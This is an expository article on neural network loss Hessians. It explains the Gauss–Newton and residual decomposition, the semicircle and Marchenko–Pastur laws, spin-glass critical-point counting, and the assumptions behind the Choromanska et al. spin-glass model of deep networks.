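# Random matrix theory and spin-glass models of the Hessian spectrum of neural networks

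## What is the Hessian of a neural network's loss, and what does its spectrum show?

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to its weights, where the loss measures how badly the network fits its training data. The eigenvalues of the Hessian describe how the loss curves around the current weights, upwards in some directions, downwards in others and hardly at all in the rest. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a million rows and columns, so researchers can rarely write out the matrix or find all its eigenvalues. One theoretical approach to predicting the eigenvalues treats the loss as the energy of a spin glass, a model that physicists devised for magnets with disordered interactions. Another splits the Hessian into two parts and treats each as a large random matrix.

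### The loss and its second derivatives

A neural network is a function f that turns an input x, say an image, into K output numbers, say one score per class. What it computes depends on P adjustable numbers, its weights, which make up a vector θ. Each of the N training examples pairs an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and the loss is the average misfit over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

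For a numerical target, ℓ is usually the squared error ½(f − y)². For classification and language models, the network turns its scores into probabilities, and ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer.

The gradient g is the vector of the P first derivatives ∂L/∂θⱼ, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent trains the network by stepping the other way, from θ to θ − ηg, where η is a small positive number, the step size. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives ∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ, one for each pair of weights. For a small change δ in the weights, the two together give

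L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, which is why Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8*, use the eigenvalues to describe the main features of the loss surface. An eigenvector is a direction v that H only rescales, so that Hv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Moving a distance t along a unit eigenvector adds ½λt² to the loss, in addition to the gradient's contribution. Each eigenvalue is therefore the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, and near θ the loss surface is a sum of P parabolas, one along each eigenvector.

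The spectrum of the Hessian is the set of its eigenvalues. When P is in the millions, a histogram of the eigenvalues is more useful than a list. The spectral density ρ(λ) is that histogram with very narrow bins, scaled to have a total area of 1. The bulk is the continuous mass that holds nearly all the eigenvalues. An outlier is an eigenvalue separated from the bulk by a gap, and the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue.

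At a critical point the gradient is zero, and the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues determine the type of point. If all are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a minimum. If all are negative, it is a maximum, and if the signs are mixed, it is a saddle. The index of the point is the number of negative eigenvalues, which some papers divide by the number of parameters, P. Along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, the second-order expansion is flat, and only higher derivatives can determine whether the loss rises or falls.

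### What the eigenvalues do to a step of gradient descent

Let u be the distance along one eigenvector from the turning point of its parabola. The gradient in that direction is λu, so one gradient descent step with learning rate η changes u to (1 − ηλ)u. The multiplier 1 − ηλ therefore determines how u changes from step to step.

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1. Along a direction with eigenvalue 1, the multiplier is 0.9, so the distance to the minimum shrinks by a tenth at each step. With eigenvalue 0.01 the multiplier is 0.999, and gradient descent needs about 700 steps to halve the distance. With eigenvalue 15 the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. With eigenvalue 25 the multiplier is −1.5, so each step overshoots and ends farther away. Divergence begins above λ = 2/η, which here is 20. With eigenvalue zero the multiplier is 1, and the weights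 don't move along that direction. With a negative eigenvalue the multiplier is above 1, so the weights move away from the maximum along that direction, faster at each step.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) lists the flat, concave and overly sharp cases as the three ways a direction can fail to converge. In a real network the concave case often helps, because the loss falls as the weights leave a saddle, and it lasts only until the weights have moved too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) therefore excludes directions of negative curvature before assessing whether training is stable. Movement along the remaining directions stays bounded if the sharpness is at most 2/η. This threshold applies to training on the full data set. Large networks train on mini-batches, small random samples of the examples,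 and the Hessian varies between batches, which is another source of instability.

### Splitting the Hessian in two

Differentiating the loss twice separates the Hessian into two matrices with very different properties. For a single example, a single output and the squared error, the first derivative is

∂L/∂θⱼ = (f − y) ∂f/∂θⱼ

Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two terms at the next step:

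∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = (∂f/∂θⱼ)(∂f/∂θₖ) + (f − y) ∂²f/∂θⱼ∂θₖ

The first term contains only first derivatives of the output and forms the Gauss–Newton part, G. The second multiplies the output's own second derivatives by the current error and forms the residual part, S. So H = G + S. The same calculation works for any smooth loss and any number of outputs, as *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) sets out. Write Jᵢ for the K × P matrix of first derivatives of the outputs on example i, and Aᵢ for the K × K matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. Then

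G = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ

S = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ(xᵢ)

The University of Toronto's *Taylor approximations* (2021) also derives G by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights. A linear function's second derivatives are zero, so S disappears from the Hessian, leaving only G.

**G has no negative eigenvalues if the loss ℓ is convex in the outputs.** For any direction v, vᵀGv is the average over examples of uᵀAᵢu, where u = Jᵢv is the change in the outputs that v produces, and convexity makes every such term non-negative. For the squared error, Aᵢ is the identity matrix and uᵀAᵢu is the squared length of u. For the cross-entropy with predicted probabilities p, Aᵢ is diag(p) − ppᵀ and uᵀAᵢu is the variance of the numbers u₁ to u_K when class k has probability pₖ. *Error whitening* (2026) notes that convexity in the outputs does not carry over to the weights,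 so the loss surface over the weights has saddles and hollows even though ℓ has none. All of that non-convexity enters through S, which *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) therefore calls the non-convex contribution. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) warns that replacing H with G loses all the negative curvature.

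**G has limited rank.** The rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. Each Jᵢ has K rows, so each example adds at most K to the rank, and G has rank at most N × K. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (Granziol, 2020) also states this bound. With a million weights, 10,000 images and 10 classes, at most 100,000 eigenvalues of G can be non-zero, so at least 900,000 are zero. In general, when the capacity ratio φ = P/(NK) is above 1, at least a fraction 1 − 1/φ of G's eigenvalues are exactly zero. The bound doesn't limit the rank for a large language model, because the number of training tokens times the vocabulary size far exceeds the number of weights.

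**S shrinks with the errors.** Under the squared error, each example's contribution to S carries the factor f − y, so a network that reproduces every target has S = 0 and H = G. Under the cross-entropy, the factor is p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If the network gives the right class a probability of 1 − ε, *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) bounds both the norm of Aᵢ and the sum of the absolute errors by 2ε. G and S therefore both go to zero as ε does, provided that the derivatives of the scores stay bounded. Under the squared error, G does not vanish at a perfect fit.

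A classifier can have zero training error without fitting the data perfectly. If it gives every right answer a probability of 0.6, it makes no mistakes on the training set, yet its errors p − y are still 0.4 in size and S remains. Granziol calls the belief that H becomes G at zero training error a misconception. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the size of S also depends on how strongly the network's outputs curve as a function of its weights. A very wide network is almost linear in its weights throughout training, so G can be close to H even while the errors are large.

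### A network with two weights

The smallest example that shows all this has two weights in a row, f = a·b, with input 1 and target y = 2. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the output is 0.5 and the error f − y is −1.5. The first derivatives of the output are ∂f/∂a = b = 0.5 and ∂f/∂b = a = 1. The only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, ∂²f/∂a∂b = 1.

| Matrix | Rows | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| G | (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | 0 and 1.25 |
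| S | (0, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0) | −1.5 and 1.5 |
| H = G + S | (0.25, −1) and (−1, 1) | about −0.44 and 1.69 |

G has one non-zero eigenvalue, the most the rank bound allows with one example and one output. The eigenvector of H with the negative eigenvalue is (0.82, 0.57), a direction in which both weights grow together. In that direction G contributes a curvature of +0.96 and S contributes −1.40, so the loss curves downwards only because of S. The diagonal entries of S are zero because f is linear in each weight when the other is fixed. In deep linear networks, whole diagonal blocks of S are zero for the same reason, and *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* uses this to trace all the diagonal blocks of the Hessian to G.

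The loss is zero along the curve of minima a·b = 2. The error is zero there, so S is zero and the eigenvalues of H are those of G, 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the fit does not change. The other eigenvalue varies along the curve, from 5 at (2, 1) to 16.25 at (4, 0.5). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 can settle at (2, 1), where the limit 2/λ is 0.4, but it cannot stay near (4, 0.5), where the limit is 0.12, even though both points fit perfectly. The origin is also a critical point. The first derivatives of f are zero there, so G is zero and H equals S, with eigenvalues −2 and 2. The origin is therefore a saddle of index 1, or one half when the index is given as the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative.

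### Why anyone would treat the matrix as random

With two weights, the eigenvalues of H can be found in a line of algebra, but with a million weights H has about 500 billion distinct entries, each a complicated function of the weights and the data. Physicists faced a similar obstacle in the 1950s. In quantum mechanics, the energy levels of an atomic nucleus are the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, the Hamiltonian, and for heavy nuclei that matrix was largely unknown (*The Rise of Stochasticity in Physics*, 2025). Eugene Wigner proposed drawing its entries at random. His reasoning, as paraphrased in *Nuclei, Primes and the Random Matrix Connection* (2009), was that the interactions are so complex that each entry might as well be random, and that the eigenvalues of one large matrix tend to look like the average over all such matrices.

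Dyson (1962), in *Statistical Theory of the Energy Levels of Complex Systems. I*, made the argument most sharply. Neutron experiments had measured runs of about a hundred consecutive levels near the millionth level of a heavy nucleus, where no theory could predict levels individually. Dyson proposed giving up exact knowledge of "the nature of the system itself", where ordinary statistical mechanics gives up exact knowledge of the system's state, and asking what a typical system with the right symmetries would do. He accepted that a particular nucleus might differ from the average, and wrote that a deviation would be informative because it would reveal structure that the random model leaves out.

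In physics, random matrices reproduce the spacings between neighbouring nuclear levels very well, but not the overall density of levels. Dyson called the density that Wigner's model predicts "totally unlike the level distribution of a nucleus". *Random matrix theory* (Baron, 2026) explains that the statistics of the spacings hardly change from one random model to another, while the density depends on the model. Work on neural networks mostly tries to predict the density, the fraction of negative eigenvalues and the position of the spectrum's edge, so it relies on the part of the theory that nuclear data did not support. The success in physics is a reason to try the method, but only a comparison with measured spectra can justify the result.

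### The semicircle law and the Marchenko–Pastur law

The standard model of a symmetric matrix without structure is the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, or GOE. Its entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, apart from the constraint that the matrix be symmetric. For an n × n matrix the entries off the diagonal have variance σ²/n and those on it have twice that. As n grows, the spectral density approaches the semicircle law:

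ρ(λ) = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²) for −2σ ≤ λ ≤ 2σ, and zero elsewhere

The curve is a half-ellipse centred on zero, with as many negative as positive eigenvalues, and it stops dead at 2σ on either side.

Baron gives a short derivation of the semicircle law, shown here for σ = 1. Let W be the matrix and g(z) the average of 1/(z − λ) over its eigenvalues, which is also the average diagonal entry of the inverse of z − W. The formula for inverting a matrix in blocks expresses each diagonal entry of this inverse in terms of the matrix left after deleting the corresponding row and column. In a large matrix, the random terms average out and deleting one row barely changes g. This leaves g = 1/(z − g), a quadratic equation with the solution g = (z − √(z² − 4))/2. For real z between −2 and 2, the square root is imaginary, and the absolute value of the imaginary part of g, divided by π, is the eigenvalue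 density. The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the entries and requires their higher moments to shrink fast enough, so entries of ±1/√n chosen by coin toss give the same semicircle.

Matrices like G call for a different law. Random matrices of this kind are older than Wigner's: *The matrix Dyson equation and its applications for random matrices* (2019) traces them to the statistician John Wishart, who in 1928 studied the covariance matrices that come from random samples. Let X be a matrix with p rows and n columns of independent entries with mean zero and variance σ², and form M = XXᵀ/n. If p and n grow with a fixed ratio c = p/n, the spectral density of M approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning*, state it as a theorem that does not need Gaussian entries:

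ρ(λ) = √((λ − λ₋)(λ₊ − λ)) / (2πσ²cλ) for λ₋ ≤ λ ≤ λ₊, where λ± = σ²(1 ± √c)²

When c is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues is also exactly zero. The curve is a hump over positive values, steep on the left and trailing off to the right. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, it runs from 0.09 to 2.91. With σ = 1 and c = 4, three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 9.

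The two parts of the Hessian resemble these random matrices. For the squared error, G is a product of this form up to a constant, where p is the number of weights and n is the number of examples times outputs. Then c is the capacity ratio φ, and the weight of the spike at zero exactly matches the rank bound. Like the semicircle, S has no preferred sign in the two-weight example. *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (Pennington and Bahri, 2017) therefore models each part with its own law and combines the two. Combining them also requires free independence, the large-matrix counterpart of statistical independence. Both laws require independent entries, but the entries of J in a real network are products that share the same weights and inputs, so independence is an assumption for G and S.

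### Random initialisation

Before training, the program draws each weight independently, usually from a Gaussian or uniform distribution with mean zero. The variance is usually inversely proportional to the layer's width, so that signals neither explode nor die out as they pass through the network. The weights are random because if all the weights in a layer started out equal, every unit in the layer would receive the same gradient, and the units would remain copies of one another.

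At initialization the weights are random by construction and H is a function of them, so its spectrum has a definite probability distribution that theory can in principle derive. Wigner, by contrast, had to argue that a complicated matrix might as well be random. The two-weight network is a simple example. If a and b are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and the target is still 2, H has two positive eigenvalues when a·b lies between 2/3 and 2, and one negative eigenvalue otherwise. The chance of a negative eigenvalue is about 87 per cent.

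H is not a GOE matrix even when the weights are random. A million independently drawn weights determine all 500 billion distinct entries of H, so those entries cannot be independent, whereas the distinct entries of a GOE matrix are. A theory of the spectrum at initialisation either works out the effect of this dependence or assumes that it does not matter.

After the first training step, the weights depend on the data, so treating them as random is harder to justify. Pennington (2017), in *Understanding and Improving Deep Learning with Random Matrix Theory*, defended the random-matrix approach by arguing that an exact theory of deep learning is probably either intractable or uninformative. Ge and colleagues conjecture that training changes the random initial weights only by low-rank matrices, which would preserve most of the randomness. This conjecture does not automatically extend to the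 Hessian H, because the entries of H involve products of weights from many layers, and a low-rank change in each layer can still change entries throughout H.

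## What does the energy surface of a spin glass look like?

A spin glass is a magnet in which the forces between atoms are disordered. In iron, neighbouring atoms have the least energy when their spins, the tiny magnets they carry, point the same way, so the spins line up. In the early 1970s experimenters found alloys that behaved like none of the known kinds of magnet, as Subag (2026) recounts in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*. Edwards and Anderson proposed a model in 1975 in which the force between each pair of neighbours is random, so some pairs have less energy when their spins point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. In the same year Sherrington and Kirkpatrick let every pair of spins interact. In such models no arrangement of the spins minimizes the energy of every pair at once, and the total energy can have a huge number of local minima of similar depth.

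*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015) later compared a network's loss to a smoother relative of these models, the spherical p-spin glass, whose energy surface mathematicians know in great detail.

### A random polynomial on a sphere

In the spherical p-spin glass, Λ continuous variables σ₁, …, σ_Λ replace the spins, and they interact p at a time:

U(σ) = Λ^(−(p−1)/2) Σ J(i₁, …, i_p) σ_i₁ ⋯ σ_i_p, with σ₁² + … + σ_Λ² = Λ

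The sum runs over all Λ^p ordered choices of p indices, and the coefficients J are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The constraint confines σ to a sphere of radius √Λ. Once the coefficients are drawn, U is an ordinary polynomial of degree p.

At any given point the sum has variance Λ^p, so the factor in front of it gives U a variance of Λ and a typical size of √Λ. The lowest value of U on the sphere is much larger in magnitude, of order Λ, because the sphere has so many directions. The natural measure is therefore the energy per variable, u = U/Λ. With p = 3 and Λ = 1000, a randomly chosen point typically has u within about 0.03 of zero, while the lowest point is near −1.66.

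The energies at two points have covariance ΛR^p, where R is the overlap, the inner product of the two points divided by Λ. Points at right angles have independent energies. Because the covariance depends only on the overlap, all points on the sphere are statistically alike.

### The Hessian at a given energy

With p = 2 the energy is σᵀMσ for a GOE matrix M, and linear algebra gives the whole surface. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, treat this as the trivial case. The critical points are the eigenvectors of M, each in two opposite directions, so there are 2Λ of them. At an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the energy per variable is λ and the Hessian is 2(M − λI), restricted to directions along the sphere, so the energy sets the multiple of the identity subtracted from the random matrix. The eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue is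 the minimum, the next has index 1, and so on up to the maximum.

The same is true for every p. To see why, rotate the sphere so that the point of interest is the pole, where σ_Λ = √Λ and all the other variables are zero. Then most terms of the polynomial vanish, and different derivatives pick out different coefficients:

- The energy depends on a single coefficient, the one whose indices all equal Λ, and u is that coefficient divided by √Λ.
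- The slope in direction i depends on the p coefficients in which i appears once and every other index is Λ.
- The second derivative in directions i and j depends on the p(p−1) coefficients in which i and j each appear once. Each enters with weight 1/√Λ, so the entry has variance p(p−1)/Λ.

The energy, the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives, W, share no coefficients, so they are independent. W is a GOE matrix of size Λ − 1, and its semicircle has radius 2√(p(p−1)).

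The curvature of the sphere adds the shift. A step of length t along the surface lowers σ_Λ by about t²/(2√Λ). Near the pole U grows as the p-th power of σ_Λ, so its outward slope is pU/√Λ. The product changes the energy by −½put², which is a curvature of −pu in every direction at once. The Hessian at a point of energy u is therefore

H = W − pu·I

Its spectrum is a semicircle with centre −pu and radius 2√(p(p−1)). Lowering the energy slides the whole semicircle to the right without changing its shape. Its left edge reaches zero when −pu = 2√(p(p−1)), which gives the threshold

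u = −E∞, where E∞ = 2√((p−1)/p)

For p = 3 the radius is 4.90 and the threshold is −1.633.

| Energy per variable u | Centre of the semicircle | Range of the eigenvalues | Share that are negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.90 to 4.90 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −3.40 to 6.40 | 31% |
| −1 | 3 | −1.90 to 7.90 | 14% |
| −1.5 | 4.5 | −0.40 to 9.40 | 1.4% |
| −1.633 | 4.90 | 0 to 9.80 | 0 |

A random point has energy near zero, so it belongs to the first row. If a network's loss were a function of this kind, half of the Hessian's eigenvalues would be negative at random initialisation. As training lowered the loss, the share of negative eigenvalues would fall as shown in the last column.

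### Turning a count into a determinant

The table describes the Hessian at any point of a given energy. Counting the critical points takes another tool, the Kac–Rice formula. In one dimension, the critical points of a function g are the zeros of its slope g′. A narrow spike of unit area, placed wherever g′ equals zero, gives the integral ∫δ(g′(x))dx. Each zero contributes 1/|g″| to it, because a steep slope crosses zero quickly and a shallow one lingers near it. Multiplying by |g″| inside the integral makes every zero count exactly once. In many dimensions the determinant of the Hessian takes the place of g″:

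number of critical points = ∫ δ(∇U(σ)) |det H(σ)| dσ

Averaging over the random coefficients turns the right-hand side into the probability density of a zero gradient times the average of |det H|. For the spherical glass, every point contributes equally, which leaves the average of |det H| to compute for a shifted GOE matrix.

The absolute value is essential but awkward to handle. Kent-Dobias (2026) shows in *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking* that without it, each critical point counts as +1 or −1 according to whether its index is even or odd, and the total depends only on the topology of the space. On a circle, for example, a smooth function with isolated peaks and dips has as many maxima as minima, so the signed count is always zero.

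Fyodorov's *Complexity of Random Energy Landscapes* (2004) reduced the mean number of stationary points, another name for critical points, to the average absolute value of a random determinant, and solved the problem exactly for a random function added to a quadratic bowl. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) credits him as the first to turn such a count into a random-matrix problem. The result has a sharp transition at a critical stiffness of the bowl. If the stiffness is m times this critical value, and m is below 1, the mean number of stationary points grows exponentially with the dimension, at a rate of ½(m² − 1) − ln m per dimension. The rate is 0.32 at m = ½ and falls to zero as m approaches 1. In a stiffer bowl, the mean number no longer grows exponentially.

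### How many minima there are

For the spherical glass, Auffinger and colleagues found an identity that removes the determinant. If M is a GOE matrix, |det(M − xI)| is the product of the distances from x to the eigenvalues of M. The same product appears in the joint density of GOE eigenvalues, where it makes them repel. So the energy u, suitably rescaled, behaves like an extra eigenvalue in a GOE matrix one size larger. A critical point has index k exactly when this extra eigenvalue has k others below it.

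The complexity is the exponential growth rate of a count, (1/Λ) times the logarithm of the mean number. For critical points of all indices with energy per variable below u, Auffinger and colleagues obtained

Θ(u) = ½ ln(p−1) − (p−2)u²/(4(p−1)) for −E∞ ≤ u ≤ 0

and for those of a fixed index k

Θ_k(u) = ½ ln(p−1) − (p−2)u²/(4(p−1)) − (k+1) I(u) for u ≤ −E∞

Θ_k(u) = ½ ln(p−1) − (p−2)/p for u ≥ −E∞

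Here I(u) = (2/E∞²) ∫ √(z² − E∞²) dz, with z running from u to −E∞. The probability of finding one eigenvalue outside the semicircle, as far out as u, decays exponentially with the number of variables at rate I(u). A minimum below the threshold needs one such eigenvalue, a role played by the energy itself, and a saddle of index k needs k more below it.

The two branches of Θ_k meet at −E∞, since substituting u² = 4(p−1)/p into the first gives the second. Choromanska and colleagues reprint the formula with (p−2)/(4(p−1)) in place of (p−2)/p, which makes Θ_k discontinuous. With their constant, the count of minima for p = 3 and Λ = 1000 would jump from exp(13) to exp(222) at the threshold.

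With p = 3, the total number of critical points grows like exp(0.347Λ), which is more than 10¹⁵⁰ for 1000 variables. The number of minima grows like exp((½ ln 2 − ⅓)Λ) = exp(0.0132Λ), which is about half a million for 1000 variables. These figures use only the exponential rate. For critical points below −E∞, a sharper formula in the same paper includes a factor that shrinks as Λ^(−1/3), which lowers the mean number to some tens of thousands.

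So minima are a fraction of about exp(−Λ/3) of all critical points. That is tiny, but far larger than the probability that a GOE matrix has only positive eigenvalues, which is of order exp(−cΛ²) for a positive constant c. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, call the semicircle stiff because pushing its eigenvalues into any other arrangement reduces the probability by a factor of that order. The Hessian of a random function is much more likely to have only positive eigenvalues, because the whole semicircle can shift to the right without changing shape. In the spherical glass, this shift requires only a low enough energy, which has a probability exponentially small in Λ. The stiffness also explains why the table holds at critical points as well as at random ones. Kac–Rice weights each point by |det H|, which is exponential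 in Λ and too weak to change the shape of the semicircle.

### Layers below the threshold

Above −E∞, the semicircle extends below zero, and the number of negative eigenvalues at a critical point is proportional to Λ. The probability of finding any critical point of fixed index k above this threshold is of order exp(−cΛ²), so all the minima and all the saddles with only a few downward directions lie at or below −E∞.

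Below the threshold, a first-moment argument limits how low in energy critical points of each index can occur. If the mean number of points of some kind is exp(−cΛ), the probability that one exists is at most exp(−cΛ). Points of index k or more therefore almost never occur below −E_k, the energy at which Θ_k falls to zero. For p = 3, E₀ ≈ 1.657, E₁ ≈ 1.653 and E₂ ≈ 1.650, and the values approach E∞ ≈ 1.633 as k grows. Between −1.657 and −1.653 the only critical points are minima. Saddles of index 1 join them between −1.653 and −1.650, then saddles of index 2, and so on. *Dynamics of glassy systems*, a set of physics lecture notes, gives the same ordering: minima are the most numerous at every energy below the threshold, followed by index-1 saddles, and at the threshold all fixed indices become equally common on the exponential scale.

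The layers also put a lower bound on the barriers between minima. Any path from the lowest minimum to another must climb at least to the lowest saddle of index 1, a rise of Λ(E₀ − E₁), or about 0.004Λ for p = 3. The barrier therefore grows at least in proportion to Λ.

The layers are distinct only when Λ is very large. At u = −1.645, near the middle of the band, I(u) is about 0.0012, so an index-1 saddle is rarer than a minimum by a factor of exp(−0.0012Λ). This factor is around 10⁻⁵² for 100,000 variables, but only about a third for 1000 variables, where the layers overlap.

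The mean number of critical points can be misleading when a few rare samples contain most of them. Auffinger and colleagues could control only the mean, so they used the Parisi formula, a result from physics that Talagrand had proved, to confirm that the lowest energy is −E₀ for even p ≥ 4. *The complexity of spherical p-spin models* (2015) counted pairs of critical points to show that, for every p ≥ 3 and at energies between −E₀ and −E∞, the mean of the squared count approaches the square of the mean. The count in a typical sample is therefore close to its average. *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model* (2020) extended this to saddles of any fixed index, though only on the exponential scale. Subag also notes that in models that mix polynomials of several degrees, the mean count need not describe a typical sample.

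### Why the index grows as the 3/2 power

Just above the threshold, only the left tip of the semicircle lies below zero. Near its edge the semicircle's density rises as the square root of the distance from the edge. If the edge is at −s, the share of negative eigenvalues is the area under a square-root curve from 0 to s, which is proportional to s^(3/2). The edge moves in proportion to the energy, so the share grows as the 3/2 power of the energy above the threshold. With the constants included, it is

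α ≈ (4√2/(3π)) δ^(3/2) ≈ 0.60 δ^(3/2), where δ = (u + E∞)/E∞

For p = 3 and u = −1.5, the approximation gives 1.4 per cent for the fraction of negative Hessian eigenvalues at a critical point, which matches the exact value. At u = −1 it gives 14.5 per cent, and the exact value is 13.6 per cent. The 3/2 power follows whenever the spectrum has a square-root edge that moves smoothly through zero as the energy changes. Pennington and Bahri found the same power in a random-matrix model of a neural network's loss.

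Bray and Dean derived the law, with the same coefficient, for a different family, the Gaussian random functions on flat space whose correlation between two points depends only on the distance between them. Here too the Hessian spectrum is a semicircle with a movable centre, and nearly all critical points at a given energy have an index close to one value. Below a critical energy ε_c, that value is zero and the typical critical point is a minimum. Above a second threshold, all critical points are maxima.

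In the pure spherical model, every minimum lies in a narrow band near the bottom, but this does not hold for random functions in general. The energy fixes the position of the semicircle exactly on the sphere with a single degree p, whereas on flat space the position can vary at a given energy. Minima on flat space therefore also exist above ε_c, and Bray and Dean found that most of them are generally there. If the correlation falls off as 1/(1 + x), where x is half the squared distance divided by the dimension, their formulas put ε_c at −2.12 per dimension and the most common energy of a minimum at −1.41, where the typical critical point is a saddle with 11 per cent of its eigenvalues negative.

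Later work made these flat-space counts rigorous. *Complexity of Gaussian random fields with isotropic increments* (2022) computes the mean number of critical points of a given index for a wider class of functions. *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (Azaïs and Delmas, 2025) shows that the results depend on how fast the region grows with the dimension. In one of three regimes, the mean number of critical points shrinks exponentially, and in another, the critical energy is the same for every index. The critical points form layers like those on the sphere only in the third regime. The Bargmann–Fock field, a much-studied function, has only two of the regimes.

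The 3/2 law did not match the simulations of glass-forming liquids that Bray and Dean compared it with. In those simulations, the index rose linearly with the energy, for indices up to about a tenth of the dimension. Bray and Dean offered two explanations: the energy of a liquid may not resemble a Gaussian random function, or the simulations may have sampled a biased set of critical points. The simulations began from configurations in thermal equilibrium and searched nearby, whereas the theory counts every critical point once.

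## How was a deep network turned into a spin glass, and which steps are assumed?

Choromanska and colleagues started with a feed-forward network and arrived at the energy of the spherical p-spin glass, where p is the number of layers of weights. The network has one output, sorts inputs into two classes and uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The first step is exact algebra, and every later step replaces part of the network with a simpler random object.

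### The output as a sum over paths

Take one input x, two hidden units with incoming weights u₁ and u₂, and outgoing weights v₁ and v₂. The output is

f = x z₁u₁v₁ + x z₂u₂v₂

where z₁ is 1 if the first unit is on and 0 if it is off, and likewise z₂. Each term belongs to one path from input to output. At any depth the output has the same form:

f(x; w) = q Σⱼ x(j) zⱼ wⱼ₁wⱼ₂⋯wⱼₚ

Here j runs over all paths, x(j) is the input where path j starts, and wⱼₖ is the path's weight in layer k. The state zⱼ is 1 only if every unit on the path is on, and q is a fixed scale factor. The number of paths, Ψ, is the product of the layer widths, and its p-th root Λ becomes the number of variables in the glass.

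A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has p = 3 and 88,500 weights. It has 7.84 million paths, which gives Λ ≈ 199.

### Coin flips for the units

Choromanska and colleagues assume that each path's state zⱼ is random and equals 1 with the same probability τ for every path, independently of the inputs. They average over the states, which replaces every zⱼ with τ.

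In a real network, the weights and the input together determine which units are on. In the example, the states of 200 hidden units determine which of the 7.84 million paths are active, and a unit that is off makes every path through it inactive. The averaging also removes the nonlinearity. If Wₖ is the matrix of weights in layer k, the averaged output is qτ xᵀW₁W₂⋯Wₚ, which is a deep linear network.

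Averaging over the ReLU activations can remove poor local minima, as a network with one hidden unit shows. Let f = a·max(0, b), with input 1, target 1 and loss ½(f − 1)². Wherever b is negative, the output is zero and the loss stays at ½ under small changes to the weights. Every such point is a local minimum in the weak sense that no nearby point has lower loss, although the loss can reach zero elsewhere. The averaged network, f = τab, has no such minima. So a proof that the averaged network has no poor local minima does not carry over to the ReLU network.

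In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that units switch on and off like coin flips. If it held, every unit would be on for about the same share of inputs, with a sampling error of at most half a percentage point over 10,000 inputs. They measured these shares in fully connected and convolutional networks, before and after training, on Gaussian noise and on MNIST handwritten digits. With ReLUs, the shares differed widely from unit to unit except in an untrained fully connected network given noise. The share of units that were on for a given input varied much less. The test is lenient, since two units that always switched together could pass it. Baskerville and colleagues call this assumption "the weakest link" in both their work and the original.

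### A loss that is linear in the output

Averaging the loss over the coin flips gives the loss of the averaged output only if the loss is linear in the output, so Choromanska and colleagues use two losses that they can make linear. For the absolute loss |y − f|, they set the two possible targets at plus and minus the largest value the output can take, so y − f never changes sign for a given target. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), they replace the maximum with another coin flip, independent of the output. In a real network, whether an example contributes to the hinge loss depends on the output, because the loss is zero once the network classifies the example correctly by a sufficient margin.

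A linear loss has zero second derivative with respect to the output, so the Gauss–Newton part G is zero and the whole Hessian is the residual part S. The spin-glass predictions about the Hessian are therefore predictions about S, plus the shift from the spherical constraint. S does not shrink as the fit improves, because the slope of a linear loss is constant.

The labels also have no effect on the spin glass, because multiplying a zero-mean Gaussian variable by −1 does not change its distribution. The glass is therefore the same for correct labels and random ones. If every example has its own independent Gaussian coefficients, averaging over N examples gives Gaussian coefficients that are smaller by a factor of √N. Changing the number of examples then rescales the surface without changing its shape, so the capacity ratio φ does not affect the shape of the predicted spectrum.

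### One input feeds many paths

In the example, 10,000 paths start from each of the 784 inputs. Choromanska and colleagues replace the 784 inputs with 7.84 million independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each path. They call this the fully decoupled model. They justify it by arguing that no theory of the loss surface existed with or without the dependence between paths that share an input, that statistical learning theory relies on similar assumptions, and that real networks resembled the spin glass in their experiments.

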